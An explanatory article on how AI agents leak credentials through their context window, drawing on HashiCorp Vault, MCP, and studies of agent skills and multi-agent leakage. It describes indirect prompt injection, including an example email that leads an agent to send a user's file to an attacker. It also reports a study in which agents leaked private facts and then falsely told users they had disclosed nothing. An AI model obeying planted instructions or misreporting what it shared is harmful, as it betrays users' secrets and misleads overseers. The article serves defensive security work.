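# How AI agents expose secrets by reading credentials into the model's context window

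## Agents, credentials, vaults and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, which let it search files, query databases, send email or change a website. Most of the services behind those tools require a credential, such as a password, an access token or an API key (a string that a service issues to a program to recognise its requests). Organisations often keep credentials in a vault, which stores them encrypted and releases them to authorised callers. When an agent fetches a credential from a vault, the value often comes back as plain text that the model reads along with its other input, which may include web pages, files and emails from strangers. An instruction hidden in that input can lead the agent to repeat the credential or send it elsewhere.

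### Tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number. Software turns the input into a sequence of these numbers. The model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the output is complete. An API key goes through this process like any other text. It merely takes more tokens than ordinary prose of the same length, because random characters seldom match whole words. (Access tokens, which are credentials, have nothing to do with these tokens. The field uses one word for both.)

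The context window is all the text that the model can read when it produces its next output. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists what this includes: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message so far, documents and images, tool descriptions, tool results, and the output in progress. Many current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, the length of several long novels, so a forty-character key takes up almost none of the available space.

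The model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so the software around it resends the whole conversation each time. A credential that enters at the third step is therefore in the input at every later step until something removes it. On long tasks, many systems replace the older part of the conversation with a summary when the text approaches the context window's limit. This step, known as compaction, may remove the credential.

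### The agent loop and the harness

A model cannot run a program or open a file. It can only write text, and other software has to act on that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle, which is much the same in most agents:

1. The software sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
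3. The software reads the tool call, runs the operation and collects the output.
4. The software sends a new request that holds the earlier messages, the tool call and the output, now labelled as a tool result.
5. The model continues from there, with another tool call or with a final answer.

A simple question may take two or three passes, while a larger programming task can chain dozens of tool calls, according to Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, a study of confidentiality in agents, write the result as a growing transcript:

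τₙ = (system prompt, user request, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each aᵢ is either text the model wrote in ordinary language or a tool call, which consists of the tool, its inputs and its output. If the tool looked up a password, the output puts that password in the transcript, where the model reads it as "just another piece of its input".

The software in these steps is usually called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Definitions of the harness vary, however. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* limits the term to the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop, and classes the system prompt and tool descriptions as "scaffolding". *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposes four requirements: a harness runs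 a loop of reasoning, action and observation; gives the model tools; manages what enters and leaves the context window; and has at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

The third condition matters most for secrets because code that a developer wrote and can change determines whether a tool's output reaches the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model receives a tool's description and result but never the code in between, so that code can use a key without the model reading it. As a definition, though, de Macedo's test is too strict for security work because it excludes a crude wrapper that appends every tool result to the conversation, and such a wrapper can easily carry secrets into the context. A more elaborate design may do much the same. The harness described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, appends each tool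 result to the conversation and then checks whether the text has grown too long, but this check doesn't examine what the text contains.

Many tools now reach the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to agents. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries in July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the AI application as the host, which connects through a client component to one or more servers, programs that offer tools. The client requests a list of tools, sends a tool call with a name and inputs, and receives a result. In the documentation's example, the result is a line of text about the weather in San Francisco. A server that provides access to a password store could return a password in the same field. The protocol governs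 the exchange but leaves the handling of the returned text to the host, so adopting MCP does not by itself determine whether a secret reaches the model.

### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

Security engineers use "secret" broadly. HashiCorp's *What is Vault?*, the introduction to a widely used vault product, applies the term to anything whose owner wants tight control over access to it, such as tokens, API keys, passwords, encryption keys and certificates. A service treats possession of any of these values as evidence of a right to use the service.

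Many credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other party in possession can. A program puts the token in a header of its web request. The server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and covers the requested action, then serves the request without checking who sent it. The alternative is proof of possession, in which the caller shows that it holds a cryptographic key without sending the key.

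Passwords and most API keys behave like bearer tokens, in that anyone who has a copy can use it. Some services add further checks, for instance on the network address a request comes from. A thief who copies a credential leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. A token that a model has written into a chat message, a web address or a code comment works as well as the one in the vault.

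The latest version of MCP shows how easily a bearer token can end up in the model's context. This version removed sessions, and its developers recommend that servers that need to keep track of earlier calls use a handle, which is an identifier that a tool returns and the model passes back as an input in the next call. The developers consider it an advantage that the model can see the handle. If a server accepts the handle without checking who is calling, the handle is a bearer token placed in the context by design.

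### What a vault protects

Vaults address a problem older than AI agents. Organisations leave passwords and keys in source code, configuration files and other places where nobody can tell who has read them. HashiCorp's Vault keeps them in one store. A program that needs a secret first proves its identity to Vault, which gives it a client token linked to a set of policies. The program sends that token with each later request, and Vault denies any request the policies don't allow.

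HashiCorp's *Security model* lists the threats that Vault defends against. Vault encrypts all data with a 256-bit key before writing it to storage, so someone who steals the disk cannot read it. It also protects traffic between client and server from eavesdropping. If the operator has turned on audit logging, Vault records the request and the response before the client receives any secret material. Vaults also help with rotation, which means replacing a credential so that the old one stops working. HashiCorp's *5 best practices for secrets management* warns that a static secret stays the same until someone changes it by hand. For some systems, such as databases, Vault can instead create a credential on demand and revoke it when a fixed period, the lease, runs out. For systems that cannot handle such frequent changes, HashiCorp's *The 18 point secrets management checklist* recommends rotating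 credentials automatically on a slower schedule.

Vault protects a secret until it is released and can revoke it later. HashiCorp's threat model for Vault expressly excludes flaws in the clients that access it, and an agent is such a client. Suppose an agent with a valid client token requests the database password at 10:02 and writes it into an email at 10:03. Vault has worked as intended, and its log shows the authorised request but not the email. An administrator who learns of the email can revoke the password so that it no longer works, but it remains in the email and the context window. The client token needs the same care as the secrets it gives access to, because anyone who obtains it can read everything in Vault that the agent was allowed to read.

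### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can target a secret in an agent's context without having access to the agent. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as placing malicious instructions in outside material, such as public web pages or documents, that the agent later retrieves. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the user's input.

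Evertz and colleagues give an example in which a user has connected an agent to a mailbox and to cloud storage, and asks it to summarise the latest email. An attacker wrote that email and included an instruction to find a certain file in the user's storage and mail its contents to the attacker. The harness fetches the email and adds it to the model's context. The model then calls a tool to search the storage, reads the file that comes back, and makes another call to send it. The attacker needed only the user's email address, because the user's own connections let the agent receive the instruction, read the file and send the secret out.

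The model follows the email because instructions and data reach it through the same input. Evertz and colleagues explain that system text and user text arrive as plain text in a single channel, with only special marker tokens between them. Retrieved text takes the same route. In Anthropic's interface, the harness returns a tool result inside a message that carries the user's role, with a label to show what it is. During training, developers show the model examples in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the model learns to favour the system prompt, but no separate mechanism enforces this. A language model has no separate input for data, whereas database software can accept a command and its data separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command.

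Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a developer article from a company that sells login software, says that the model sees everything, including credentials, as tokens and cannot mark some of them as sensitive. This overstates the problem, since a model can often recognise an API key and will often decline to repeat it when told to keep it private. The article's practical point still holds, because the model recognises the key by making a prediction from the same text that the attacker has helped to write.

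### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* took the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had given a compiler (a program that translates source code) permission to write to the system directory where it was installed, so that it could keep statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

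Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each one inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and the list would never be complete. He attributed the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it: "It has no way to keep them apart." His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

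The agent in the email example is in a similar position, and arguably a worse one. It acts with the user's authority but takes instructions from whatever it has read, and the attacker, unlike Tymshare's customer, was never entitled to run the program. *Security Like It's 1977* (Semgrep, 2026) predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends Hardy's capabilities as the answer. The bills at Tymshare were lost even though the customer never learned a secret, obtained the compiler's permission or got a copy of anything.

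### Exposure, disclosure and misuse

Discussions of agents that leak secrets tend to conflate exposure, disclosure and misuse. Exposure means that the secret is in the model's context, whether or not anyone unauthorised has received it. Disclosure means that the secret has reached a person or system with no right to have it, and is called exfiltration when an attacker causes it deliberately. Misuse means that someone has used the credential's authority for a purpose its owner did not approve.

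Exposure and disclosure are easy to confuse, as the definition of a leak in Evertz and colleagues shows. They place a secret string s in one of the agent's tools and count a leak if s appears in some element aᵢ of the transcript. The transcript includes tool outputs, so the formula, read literally, is satisfied as soon as the agent looks up the secret, which is exposure. The definition describes disclosure only because the accompanying sentence restricts it to messages "observable to the attacker".

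A secret can be exposed without being disclosed, and disclosed without being misused. Suppose an agent whose model runs on a company's own servers searches the configuration files for the cause of a crash, and one file contains the database password. If the agent repairs the fault and never mentions the password, the secret has been exposed but nobody has received it. Had the model run at an outside provider that the company had not cleared to handle passwords, reading the file would also have disclosed the password. The agent would also disclose it by copying it into a public bug report, but no misuse would follow if a colleague noticed within minutes and changed the password before anyone tried it.

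An attacker can misuse a credential without learning it, even if it never enters the model's context. Suppose the harness adds the database password to each request after the model has written the request, so the model never sees the password. An attacker plants an instruction in a support ticket, and the agent follows it by asking the database to delete a customer's records. The harness attaches the password as usual, and the database deletes the records.

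## How a secret fetched from a vault becomes text the model reads

Agents usually fetch passwords during routine work. Suppose a company runs a nightly job that copies new orders into a reporting database. The database rejects the job's login, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the job. The agent reads `secret/myapp/database`, the path where the company's vault stores the login, and gets back five fields, including the password `j3ffAlb3rts0n`.

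The failing job is fictional, but the path, the fields and the password come from HashiCorp's tutorial *Connect AI agents to Vault using the MCP server*, which the company last tested in May 2026. The tutorial connects Vault to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, inside the VS Code editor. In the tutorial, a person enters the password from a terminal, and the agent only confirms that the entry exists. In this example, the agent also reads the password, which the tutorial's permissions allow.

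### From the vault to the context window

The connection runs through the Vault MCP server, a program that offers Vault's operations to agents as tools. HashiCorp's *MCP server tools* lists them. One tool, `list_secrets`, returns the paths of stored secrets, and another, `read_secret`, returns the value of a particular secret. The password travels as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, an administrator writes a policy and creates a Vault token tied to it, valid for eight hours in the tutorial. The developer puts the token in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to a program when the program starts. The MCP server picks it up there, so the model has no need to see it.
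2. The model writes a tool call that names `read_secret` and the path. The harness, in this case VS Code with Copilot, passes the call to the MCP server over a direct local connection.
3. The MCP server sends Vault a request with the token attached. Vault checks that the token is still valid and that its policy permits reading this path.
4. Vault fetches the encrypted record from storage and decrypts it, checking at the same time that nobody has tampered with it. It then returns the five fields as readable text.
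5. The MCP server copies the fields into a tool result, and the harness appends the result to the message history.
6. The harness sends the whole history to the model, which reads the password along with everything else.

In simplified form, the tool call looks like this:

```json
{"tool": "read_secret",
 "arguments": {"mount": "secret", "path": "myapp/database"}}
```

And the result that comes back:

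```json
{"username": "appuser",
 "host": "db.internal.example.com",
 "port": "5432",
 "database": "appdb",
 "password": "j3ffAlb3rts0n"}
```

The password has the same form as the port number. A harness could treat them differently, but one that simply appends every result to the context handles both the same way.

The harness resends this history with each request. If the repair takes twelve tool calls, one at a time, the harness makes thirteen requests, and a password that arrives with the fourth result is in the last nine unless compaction removes it. The agent may also copy the password into a command, such as one that runs a database program to test the login. That command is a tool call, so the history then holds the password twice, and a filter that checks only tool results would miss the second copy.

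When the developer closes the editor, the tutorial's launch script revokes the Vault token. The agent can no longer read from Vault, but the database still accepts the password.

### Who can read the password in each place

By the end of this sequence, the password exists in several places, each with different readers. The table also includes environment variables. The one in the example holds the Vault token, but many programs receive database passwords the same way.

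| Place | Form | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Vault's storage | Encrypted | Vault itself, once administrators have unlocked it |
| Memory of a running program | Plain text while the program needs it | That program, and anyone able to inspect its memory, such as the machine's administrator |
| Environment variable | Plain text while the program runs | The program, other programs it starts, and often anything else the same user runs |
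| Model's context | Plain text in every request until something removes it | The model, the harness, and whoever operates the model's servers |

Secrets are by far best protected in storage. After a restart, Vault cannot decrypt its data until someone supplies the root key. By default, HashiCorp splits this key into five shares, and any three are enough. Secrets are less protected in memory, and HashiCorp's threat model excludes an attacker who can inspect the memory of a running Vault.

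A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts. The tutorial unintentionally shows how this can expose a secret. Its first steps set a variable that holds a root token, which has unrestricted access to Vault. Later steps start VS Code from the same terminal with the restricted token added. The launch script doesn't remove the root token, so VS Code should inherit both. An agent that can run commands there could bring the root token into its context by listing the environment variables, a common step in debugging. This would do no harm in the tutorial, where Vault is a throwaway test server, but a developer's own terminal may well hold credentials for real systems.

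In some set-ups, particularly when a company runs the model itself, fewer people read the context than read an environment variable. The context's weakness is that the model's next action depends on all the text in it, so a sentence in a support ticket can affect what the model does with a secret. A database program that holds a password in memory does what its code specifies, and barring a bug, a support ticket cannot change that.

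### What encryption and audit logs can still do

Encryption keeps text from people who lack the key. In the example, the agent's token entitles it to the password, so Vault decrypts the password and the agent receives it in plaintext. The harness usually encrypts the conversation before sending it to the model's provider, but the provider's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

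Vault's audit log would record the agent's read with the path, the time and a hash of the password, while the message history would hold the password itself. By default, according to HashiCorp, Vault logs most text values only as a keyed hash, a code computed from the value and a secret key. Recovering the value from the hash is impractical. HashiCorp's *How to Determine Hashed Values in Audit Logs* demonstrates this with a test secret that appears in plain text on the reader's screen and as a hash in the log.

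After a leak, an investigator who finds the password on a public website can use Vault to compute its hash, then search the log for every read that returned it. But if three agents and a deployment script all read the password that week, the log cannot show which of them leaked it. Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, recommend attaching an identifier to each Vault request that ties it to a user and a session, which would lead the investigator to the right conversation. To learn what the agent did with the password after reading it, the investigator would need the harness's own records, if it kept any, and those may contain more copies of the password.

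### HashiCorp's advice about its own server

HashiCorp warns in the tutorial, under the heading "Secrets may reach the model", that the server can return secret values to Copilot, depending on the prompt. It tells readers to check their AI provider's terms on data use first. GitHub promises customers on its Business and Enterprise plans that it will not train models on their prompts, which limits one later use of the password but does not stop it from reaching the model.

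When the server was in beta, HashiCorp's overview page, *Vault MCP server*, carried a blunter disclaimer that the server might expose Vault secrets to language models and the applications that connect to it, and that nobody should use it with models or applications they did not trust. HashiCorp has since removed both the beta notice and the disclaimer, so a developer who starts there and skips the tutorial could easily miss the risk.

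Other pages are no more explicit. HashiCorp's *Prompt an AI model* suggests exact paths and clear verbs such as "read", and lists database credentials and API keys among the common things to manage, but doesn't warn readers where the values go. *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists prompt injection as a threat, but describes it as malicious input that the server executes. In the running example, the server executes only a legitimate read. The danger comes afterwards, when the model reads planted text with the password already in its context. HashiCorp's threat model excludes the inherent weaknesses of the AI model.

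For everyday use, the tutorial recommends the server for work that does not involve secret values: planning where secrets should go, naming fields, and checking that an entry exists and when it last changed. People should enter the values through Vault's command line, API or web interface because, as HashiCorp puts it, "Anything you type into Copilot leaves your Vault trust boundary."

This advice is sound, but the tutorial's way of following it probably still exposes the password to the model. The developer asks the agent for the field names of `secret/myapp/database` and tells it not to return the values. The agent lists database, host, password, port and username. Yet none of the tools that HashiCorp lists returns field names alone. The agent most likely called `read_secret`, received all five values and left them out of its answer. If so, the password stayed in the message history for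 the rest of the session, even though the developer never saw it. Telling the agent not to return the values affects only what it writes and can't stop the tool from passing them to the model.

HashiCorp's *MCP server best practices* recommends turning off `ENABLE_VAULT_OPERATIONS`, the server's main safety switch, to stop an agent from creating, editing or removing secrets, but the agent can still read them. Vault keeps a secret's values and its metadata, such as version numbers and dates, under separate paths, and the tutorial's policy grants read access to both. If an administrator left the values path out of the policy, Vault would refuse to return the values, whatever the model requested. The agent could still list paths and check dates, but it probably couldn't check field names.

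Vault has changed since HashiCorp wrote the tutorial, which uses version 1.21. HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026) list 2.2.2, released on 11 November 2026, as the newest version. In September, the company declared Agentic IAM, a group of agent features, ready for production in the paid Enterprise edition. HashiCorp describes these features as trusted identities for agents, delegated authorisation, fine-grained controls and tracing. They help determine which agent may read a secret and on whose behalf, but a permitted read that returns the value to the model still exposes it.

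A smaller but more relevant feature, added in October, lets Vault issue access tokens for certain Microsoft Azure accounts, so a developer never sees the client secret (in effect, an application's password) used to obtain the token. An agent that received such a token would still have a credential in its context, but it would typically expire much sooner than the client secret.

### Printed output, error messages and configuration files

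An agent can get the same password without calling the vault. When a harness runs a command for the model, it normally returns the command's printed output as the tool result. If the author of the nightly job forgot to remove a line that prints all its settings, the agent will receive the password when it runs the job to reproduce the failure.

Error messages can also put a secret into the model's context. Programs often write a database login as a single address that contains the user name, the password and the host. If a job prints this address when a connection fails, an agent that reads the error message to find the fault also reads the password.

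The agent will probably also open the job's configuration file, a sensible place to look for the cause of a rejected login. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, found that many MCP tools kept long-lived API keys in such files as plain text. These tools included official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. On macOS, any user of the machine could read Claude Desktop's settings file. Trail of Bits worried mainly about malware and other people with accounts on the machine, but an agent with permission to read files can open these files too. HashiCorp's tutorial avoids the problem for its own token by putting only the name of an environment variable in the configuration file.

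Sometimes the user supplies the credential, and no vault is involved. Trail of Bits describes people typing keys into the chat for the model to pass to a tool, and names Superargs as a product that relies on this. The key enters the context as soon as the user sends the message.

### A study of 17,022 agent skills

The best evidence on how often printed output exposes credentials comes from agent skills. A skill is a package that teaches an agent a task, usually with written instructions for the model and scripts for it to run. The scripts often run directly on the user's machine, where they can read environment variables and configuration files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, in February 2026.

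The researchers first searched the instructions and source code for words and patterns associated with credentials, which eliminated about half of the sample. They then looked for signs of risky handling. In the source code, they looked for credentials passed to functions that print, write to a file or send data over the network. In the written instructions, they searched for credentials mentioned near verbs such as "send" or "log", or for wording typical of prompt injection or of attempts to coax a key out of someone. These checks left 3,156 skills.

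Chen and colleagues ran each of these in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and supplied fake credentials. Each fake carried a marker unique to its skill so that the researchers could trace any copies. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times with a malicious instruction planted in material it processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had leaked a credential in at least two of the ordinary runs or in any of the attacked ones. They compared each skill's behaviour with its stated purpose and cleared 907, mostly because the skill had openly declared that it would send a credential to a service and needed to do so.

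That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The researchers judged 83 of the skills malicious and the other 437 careless. The careless skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) were classed as information exposure, mainly scripts that print credentials. One skill for Google's office software printed two tokens after login, one that gave access to the user's account and one that could obtain new access tokens when the first expired. Programmers often print values this way when testing code on their own machines, where only they see the output. In an agent, the harness captures the printed text and gives it to the model.

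Careless skills often leaked credentials without an attack. Of the 437 such skills, 200 leaked a credential in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked one in at most one ordinary run, but did leak under attack.

Chen and colleagues attribute the entire 73.5% to debug logging, but their own breakdown of the category also includes responses from other services. The figure covers only the careless issues, and it falls to 59% as a share of all 1,708 issues. The study defines "leakage" as a credential reaching any channel the skill neither declared nor needed, so the term includes exposure as well as disclosure. Only 68 skills actively sent credentials to an attacker's address.

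If the researchers' classifications are right, the sample supports a fairly firm estimate of around 5,200 affected skills across the marketplace. The true number could be higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in detail and could lose track of a password as soon as a script copied it to another variable. Test runs of at most two minutes will also miss behaviour that appears only under special conditions. The study reports that 54 of the 520 skills had credentials written into their source code but leaked nothing when run, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that kept only skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox.

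The study counted skills rather than users, so a skill that nobody installs weighs as much as a popular one. It tested only one harness, and a harness that filtered printed output before passing it to the model would give different results. Because the credentials were fake, the experiment shows that real ones could take the same path, but not how many have or whether anyone has exploited them. It also provides little evidence about agents that read a vault deliberately. For the running example, the main implication is that moving the password into Vault does not keep it out of the context if the job then prints it.

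### Using a credential without reading it

This exposure is avoidable. An agent needs the password to log in to a database, but the language model does not need to read it, because any program can send the password to the database.

In the running example, the agent could find out why the login failed and fix it without the model knowing that the password is `j3ffAlb3rts0n`. It could run a short script that fetches the password from Vault, tries to connect and prints only whether the attempt succeeded. If it succeeds but the job's own login still fails, the agent can infer that someone changed the password in Vault and that the job has an old copy. It can then edit the job to fetch the password from Vault each time it starts.

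Ordinary command-line tools can already pass a secret directly to another program. HashiCorp's manual page for Vault's *read* command describes an option that prints a single field with nothing after it, which makes the output suitable for piping. The harness then captures only what the second program prints. However, an agent that can run this pipeline can also run the *read* command alone, which prints the password into the tool result. Piping therefore prevents accidental exposure, but it cannot stop a model that decides to look at the secret or follows an instruction to do so.

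Lynch and Panchal describe a stricter arrangement, which HashiCorp publishes as a recommended design. When a user asks for a list of products, the model calls a tool that logs in to Vault, obtains a temporary database password, runs the query and returns the products. The password stays within the tool's own code, and the model has no tool that would return it. The tutorial also uses HashiCorp's software with Vault behind it. The main difference is that its `read_secret` tool returns the credential, while this tool returns the query results.

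The objection is stronger when nobody has built the right tool. An agent that has to sign in to an old website through a browser may have no way to fill in the password field except by writing out the password, and a developer in a hurry will let it. Some tasks also seem to require the value, such as checking whether a stored password ends in a stray space, although a script could do that and report only yes or no. The one task that clearly does require it is displaying the password to a user who asks for it, and that user could get it from Vault directly.

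## Where copies of the secret go after it enters the context

Suppose the coding agent has read the password `j3ffAlb3rts0n` from Vault and repaired the nightly job. The harness made thirteen requests to the model, and nine of them contained the password. If the model's provider logs each request in full, it holds nine copies. A monitoring tool that records the input to every model call holds nine more, and the harness has another in its saved history. A single read has then produced nineteen copies without any attack on the system.

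The table lists the main places where copies collect. Products differ, so the entries describe common arrangements.

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Does deleting the chat remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | The user, the harness, and often other programs the user runs | Until someone deletes the session | Usually, except from backups |
| Summary of a long session | The same readers | As long as the session | Usually |
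| Long-term memory | The agent in later sessions, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it | Until someone deletes the entry | Often not |
| Messages to other agents | Each receiving agent, its harness and its model provider | As long as each of them keeps its own history | Only if the system also deletes those histories |
| Monitoring traces | Developers, and the monitoring company if it hosts the data | A period the operator sets, often weeks or more | Usually not |
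| Provider's logs | The provider's authorised staff, and any intruder | A period in the provider's terms | Often only after a delay, and many API requests have no chat to delete |
| Provider's prompt cache | The provider's own software | Usually minutes or hours | No, but it expires by itself |

Deletion works best on the copies nearest the user, and it is too late if someone has already taken the credential. Security teams therefore replace an exposed credential instead of trying to find every copy.

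### Saved histories, summaries and notes

Many coding agents save the message history to disk so that the user can resume a session. The file holds tool results as plain text, so the password that Vault encrypts in its own storage is now also stored unencrypted in the developer's home directory. An agent that searches the disk a month later could read the password from that file into a new context.

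A password can survive compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary. The model usually writes that summary and may include the password if it seems useful for the rest of the task. For example, a note on how to log in may contain the password itself, whereas "The job had an outdated password" is harmless. The harness also has to send the old messages to the model once more to get the summary, and it may keep the full history on disk afterwards.

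The best evidence on what agents write down comes from browser agents, which often keep running notes as they move between websites. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 100 tasks. In each task, the agent learned a private fact about the user on one website, such as their subscription plan. A second website then offered one option for each possibility and a general option that worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details or other accounts to any website. Choosing the option that matched the fact counted as a leak, because the second website's log would record the choice.

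Agents leaked the fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They seldom picked an option by chance, since agents that held a different fact chose it in only 1.2% of sessions. Agents wrote the fact in their notes before reaching the second website in 93.3% of sessions when the first task required it, and in 25.5% when it did not. Once the fact was in the notes, agents leaked it more than 80% of the time in both groups. The notes may not have caused the leaks, though, because the harness also kept the full history in the context.

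These secrets were personal facts, not credentials, and the agents revealed them by clicking on something. Websites don't list possible database passwords for an agent to click on, so the 61.1% does not carry over to the nightly job. The result on notes is more useful because it suggests that an agent that has used a password to test a login is more likely to write it down than one that merely came across it in a configuration file. An agent's own account of what it shared can also be wrong. In 34.5% of the leaking sessions, the final response assured the user that the agent had disclosed no personal or account information.

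The notes in AgentTell last for one session, but long-term memory carries information between sessions, usually by saving it in files or a database and adding relevant entries to later contexts. A password saved there could reappear weeks later, in a session where the agent also reads a hostile web page. A user who deletes the original chat may not know that the entry exists.

Memory is especially risky when several people use the same agent. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can only send an agent ordinary messages and read its visible output. It distinguishes the private records the agent retrieves for its own use from those the attacker can recover, much like the difference between exposure and disclosure. The attacker recovered nearly everything retrieved by agents that had a memory, while leaks from agents that looked up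 documents were frequent but often incomplete. An assistant that remembers one customer's API key and serves the next customer from the same memory would be open to this attack. Limiting each memory to one user leaves such an attacker much less to recover, although indirect prompt injection could still reach it.

### Messages to other agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents. A coordinator might ask one agent to diagnose the failing login and another to edit the code, and send both the details so far. Each agent then has a copy of those details, including any secret, in its own context and may send them to a different model provider.

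*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information agents pass on in 1,000 scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario supplied 29 private fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, of which the task needed only three. (The paper calls this set of fields a "vault", but it is unrelated to a secrets manager.) The benchmark covers seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. The main experiment measured three of them. A leak was counted whenever an unneeded field appeared in a channel, even in different words. Five models each worked through the scenarios twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

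| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final answer contained no private data, but the messages or the shared memory did. Someone who reviewed only the final answers would miss this and conclude that adding an agent improved privacy.

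Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked, with leaks in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. El Yagoubi and colleagues elsewhere attribute the high overall rate to the attacks, but their figures contradict this. The agents seem to have shared too much because the coordinator passed on whatever it had.

Most of these leaks count as exposure in the sense used for credentials, since the receiving agent belonged to the same system and no outsider had to see the message. The researchers sorted 226 leaks by how they had detected them, and 184 were paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient was receiving treatment for diabetes, while only 18 were exact copies of planted markers. The results therefore apply more to diagnoses than to passwords, because a paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis, but a password is of little use unless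 someone copies it exactly.

The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old, dating from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1% of runs, and Mistral Large in 96.2%. Current models may well do better, although the AgentTell results give little reason to think that agents have stopped oversharing.

In a smaller test with 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues masked private fields in messages and memory unless the recipient was allowed to have them. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data that the filter had masked. Filtering only the final answer had no effect on internal leaks.

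### The chance that a later agent repeats the secret

Each agent that reads a secret has another opportunity to repeat it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, a paper that also proposes a detector for leaks in progress, describe how these opportunities add up. Suppose n agents run after the secret enters a shared context, and agent j repeats it with probability pⱼ. The chance that agent j does not repeat it is 1 − pⱼ. If the agents behave independently, the chance that none of them repeats it is the product of these terms, so

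P(at least one repeats it) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If d is the lowest of the individual chances, then

P(at least one repeats it) ≥ 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.05 and n = 5, the chance that all five agents keep the secret out of their output is at most 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the chance that at least one repeats it is at least 23%. With ten agents that chance is at least 40%, and with fourteen it is more than half.

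The formula's weak point is its assumption that agents repeat the secret independently. When one agent repeats it, the shared context gains another copy, which makes further repeats more likely. Tapwal and colleagues therefore consider the assumption conservative, but the formula gives only the probability that at least one agent repeats the secret, and further repeats don't change that probability.

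Similarities between the agents matter more, and they can make the formula overestimate the risk. Suppose that in 5% of tasks the password sits in an example command that every agent copies, and that in all other tasks every agent ignores it. Each agent still repeats the password 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five does so is also 5%, far below the supposed minimum of 23%. If no two agents ever repeated the password in the same task, the chance would be 25%. The chance for five such agents can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 25%, and it is near the top of that range if they are independent. It is probably lower for agents built on the same model with similar instructions.

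The bound holds without independence if d is the lowest chance that an agent repeats the secret when no earlier agent has done so. That chance is harder to estimate, and it may shrink along the pipeline, since the fifth agent will probably ignore a secret that the first four ignored. If even one agent cannot repeat the secret, for instance because it can only answer yes or no, then d is zero and the bound is useless, however careless the other agents are.

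Tapwal and colleagues tested a pipeline of four agents: a planner, a researcher, a coder and an executor. Each could use tools to search a simulated company's files, which contained 40 secrets, and each added its output to a context that all later agents read. With no defence, the pipeline leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of 2,000 tasks. As in AgentLeak, attacks made little difference to the leak rate, which was 70.4% for tasks with little pressure to reveal credentials and 73.5% for tasks that demanded them outright.

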